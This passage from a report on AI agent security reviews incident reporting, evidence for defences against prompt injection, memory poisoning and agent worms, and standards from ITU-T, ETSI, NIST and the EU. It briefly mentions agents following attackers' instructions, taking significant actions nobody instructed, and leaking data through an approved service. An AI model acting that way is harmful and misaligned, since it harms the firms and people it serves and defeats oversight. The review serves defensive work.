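Many incidents never become public. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January 2026, but the company missed it in its first search and found it only in August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. AI developers keep complete transcripts of their agents' work and have specialists to read them, while a small firm whose office agent sends a file to the wrong person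 may have neither. This difference helps explain why tests with reduced safeguards dominate the detailed reports from 2026.

Failed attacks are reported even less often. Suppose a list of approved recipients stops 99 out of 100 attempts to steal a firm's files. The firm investigates and publishes the one that succeeded, so readers learn only that the defence failed. A defence that stops all 100 may never appear in a report. Incident reports can therefore show that a particular boundary failed and how the damage spread, but comparing the reliability of two defences requires controlled tests or complete logs of blocked attempts.

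## Reviews of the defences and what standards require

Incident reports cannot be used to rank defences, and most pairings of a defence with an attack have not been tested. Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 defences in their 98 sources, and 660 cases in which a source linked a defence to a particular attack. Researchers had tested 278 of these links (42.1%) and found strong protection in only 32.

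### How well have researchers tested the defences?

Most of the safeguards are meant to stop an attack before it takes effect:

| Type | Purpose | Safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Keep hostile content and components out, for example with a list of approved tools | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Spot suspicious content or behaviour | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Limit the damage, for example with a sandbox or human approval | 48 | 10.6% |
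| Corrective | Remove or repair what the attack changed | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Support the response afterwards, for example by revoking access and warning others | 2 | 0.4% |

For the false accountant's address, a corrective safeguard would delete the address from the agent's notes and the contact list. Recovery would include working out which files the agent had sent and telling the people affected. The count of two may understate what researchers have proposed, because the types overlap. For example, Truong-Le and colleagues define logging as a recovery control but also mention audit logs among the detective ones. Firms can also use recovery methods from conventional security, such as restoring backups and replacing passwords, but those methods do not find a false note that an agent has since reworded and copied into other files.

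Each tested link was graded strong if the safeguard addressed the attack's core mechanism and left the attack little chance of success, partial if the safeguard helped but left important ways around it, and limited if the protection was weak, indirect or dependent on fragile assumptions. Besides the 32 strong links, 107 were partial and 139 limited. For example, a filter built on LlamaGuard, a model that screens text, gave limited protection against hostile instructions in tool descriptions.

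Strong links make up 11.5% of those tested and 4.8% of all 660. The 4.8% figure is easy to misuse because the 382 untested links count as failures. If they all turned out to be strong, the figure would be 63%.

The grades also depend on who ran the test. Researchers presenting a new attack often try it against a few existing defences, which they have little reason to tune well, and this could lower the grades. Those presenting a new defence may test it only against attacks that do not adapt to it, which could raise the grades. Two safeguards graded "strong" may also differ a good deal, because the definition sets no maximum success rate.

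Two people coded the safeguards independently; one recorded 412 and the other 218. Only 172 appeared in both sets, about 38% of the 458 distinct records. Agreement on what a safeguard protects was low (40.9%, κ = 0.37) and was measured only on these shared records. One coder might file a control under memory and the other under tools, so the review is a poor guide to what protects an agent's memory.

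They agreed much more often on a safeguard's type, in 69.1% of cases, but κ was only 0.41. So many of the safeguards are preventive that two coders would often agree by chance. The breakdown in the table is therefore almost as uncertain as the record of what each safeguard protects. The agreement figures that Truong-Le and colleagues report for their main fields do not cover the strong, partial and limited grades.

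### What do organisations use?

The review covers sources published up to July 2026 and cannot show how many firms use any of these safeguards. A survey could show this if it drew a representative sample of organisations that run agents or robots, reported the response rate and asked about specific controls. No such survey appears to be public.

Direct measurements are a partial substitute. Most of the OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined required authentication, but most of the MCP servers that Padilla audited did not use OAuth. Neither sample represents organisations in general, because both consist of systems or files left visible on the internet, and more careful owners may have kept theirs hidden.

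### ITU-T's work on agents, OpenClaw and supply chains

ITU-T, the ITU's standards arm, publishes Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. For most security topics, Study Group 17 first "determines" a draft and approves it later. Determining a draft means that members consider it mature enough for governments to review. According to ITU-T's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), the group had 25 work items on agents after its June meeting, 17 of them new. It determined one at that meeting and approved none.

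| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| X.2105, threats to software supply chains | Approved in June 2026 |
| X.2106, audits of software supply chains | Determined in June 2026 |
| X.2211, security requirements for AI systems | Determined in June 2026 |
| X.aaia-sec, framework for autonomous agents | Under study, due in late 2028 |
| Technical report on threats to OpenClaw | New work in 2026 |

The approved document in this table describes threats to software in general, not AI specifically. The OpenClaw report is due to cover threats including prompt injection, memory poisoning, leaks between sessions and supply-chain compromise. ITU-T's *Executive Summary* (2026) classes technical reports as non-normative, so the report will impose no requirements even when finished. The group's next full meeting is in January 2027.

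ITU-T's *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* (2026) also names OpenClaw as an example of a system it will cover. It extends protection to an agent's skills, scheduled tasks and changing memory. Its listed supporters are China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom, the equipment maker ZTE and the South Korean research institute ETRI. Agent software may look quite different by the time the work is finished. Work on robots is also at an early stage. ITU-T's *LS/i on SG17 new work item X.sg-eAI* (2026) announced a separate project on embodied AI in January.

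### ETSI's baseline requirements

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is further ahead. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles, covering design through disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption makes it a national standard, but not a law. The Estonian standards body's entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation.

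A firm that follows the standard must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, test it before deployment, log what the system and its users do, and maintain a tested recovery plan. It must also re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use. Developers must document where public training data came from and supply hashes for the model components they share. ETSI recommends recording each web page's address and when it was collected, so that developers can later check whether a reported poisoning attack reached their data.

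Some of ETSI's provisions are hard to verify. Developers must design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI sets no attack success rate above which a system fails. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain despite the controls. Operators may use a poorly documented component if they justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other protections.

In January 2026, Wired-Gov reported that ETSI was still developing its method for assessing conformity and that the UK government would soon align its AI security code with the standard.

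### NIST's current work on agents

NIST's guidance is voluntary for companies, but the law firm Pillsbury expects the agency's work on agents to influence procurement and possibly regulators' expectations. NIST asked the public for information on securing agents in January 2026 and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). NIST now uses "super intelligence", or SI, in places where it used to write "AI".

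The most concrete result so far came in October, from NIST and two US security agencies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include:

- limiting each agent's access to what its task needs
- allowing network connections only to approved addresses where possible
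- restricting communication between agents to intended channels
- building a way to stop agents quickly
- testing these controls before relying on them

Several of these practices address the weaknesses behind OpenAI's July incident. The agencies also advise developers to verify containment before restarting agents, a step that might have shown that OpenAI's repair was incomplete.

The practices are a poor fit for a firm whose email agent has followed an attacker's instructions, because they concern "control incidents", which are significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The agencies count a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as an instruction, so an action caused primarily by either is not a control incident. A firm that copied this definition into its response plan would leave out most of the attacks on its office agent.

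Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's approach leaves victims exposed. NIST asks developers to create channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, and to coordinate with those outsiders. But the practices are voluntary, so victims cannot demand either.

NIST's other recent documents are less settled. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announced a report on a May workshop where more than 400 participants discussed gaps in preparedness and response. As a result, NIST plans to update its general guidelines on incident response. The update would help to fill the gap in recovery, which the research literature covers least. On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft of its next attack taxonomy, which adds an index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

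### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act bind the companies they cover. The AI Act's main security duty requires providers of "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause errors. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. The CV-scoring system that read an applicant's invisible text would normally count as high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The office agent would not, unless the firm used it for a listed purpose.

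The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers therefore need to confirm the current date for their category.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

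The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, including many robots, and the cloud services these products depend on. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess the security of third-party components, draw up a software bill of materials and ship products without known exploitable flaws. They must also provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. This largely settles who has to fix security flaws in a robot. The Act does less for public registries, because it generally exempts open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

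One part of that Act has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A flaw like the one in Shark's vacuums might not trigger this duty, since there is no public evidence that criminals used it.

### The requirements beside the evidence

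Firms that face several of these schemes can use OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. It shows which controls are relevant to a risk, but not how well they work. The table below lists some common requirements with the best evidence for them.

| Control | Who requires or recommends it | Best test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
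| Least privilege | ETSI; NIST, NSA and CISA | Limits on commands stopped a worm's hostile commands in OpenClaw | The worm's text still spread in 70% of trials |
| Limits on network access | NIST, NSA and CISA | COBRA, which checks web requests and tool calls, blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks | An approved service can become a way out, as at OpenAI |
| Adversarial testing | ETSI; the AI Act for the most capable models | A public competition made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models | Testers miss attacks and triggers that they do not try |
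| Hashes for model files | ETSI | Hashes exposed changed images in web-scale datasets | A hash also matches if the original model contains a backdoor |
| Software bill of materials | Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | A study of 16,977 flagged models found that existing records only partly linked them to their users | It need not list training data |
| Recovery plan | ETSI | In a projection, cleaning half the infected assistants per cycle held a worm to 37–58% of them | Copies of a false memory may survive in other files |

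The evidence in this table is uneven. The competition was a large experiment with real attackers, whereas the recovery result comes from a mathematical projection. COBRA's result covers more than network limits, so it does not show how much those limits achieve alone.

### Should standards require controls that nobody has proved?

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) argues that minimum requirements are justified because AI already runs in healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure while the threats to it grow more sophisticated. Waiting for conclusive tests would leave those systems exposed. Many of the controls also have a long record in ordinary software, and logging and limited permissions probably remain useful when the software contains a language model.

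A cheap control needs less evidence to justify it than an expensive one. Suppose a firm expects to lose £10,000 a year to attacks on its agent. A list of approved recipients that costs £500 a year is worthwhile if it prevents more than 5% of those losses. A monitoring service that costs £8,000 a year has to prevent more than 80%. Requirements to keep records can also help produce the missing evidence. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching transcripts it had kept.

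The case against requiring a control is that the standard can outlast the evidence behind it. If a standards body had required models to resist AgentDojo's usual attack, many current models would pass, and some of those would still fail against a persistent attacker. A buyer who relied on the certificate might then give the agent too much authority. Small firms would pay for the control whether or not it worked, and staff would deal with its false alarms. Removing a requirement also takes time, because laws, contracts and audits come to refer to it.

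These objections are much stronger for some controls than for others. A rule that ordinary code must check the recipient of every payment limits the damage whichever model the firm uses, and a tester can confirm that the code works. Requiring every agent to have an injection detector, however, relies on attackers failing to adapt. Requiring the payment check now would make sense. For detectors, standards bodies could instead require vendors to publish results against attackers who know the defence, including the number of attempts and the rate of false alarms. ETSI already recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, but it does not specify how persistent the simulated attacker has to be.
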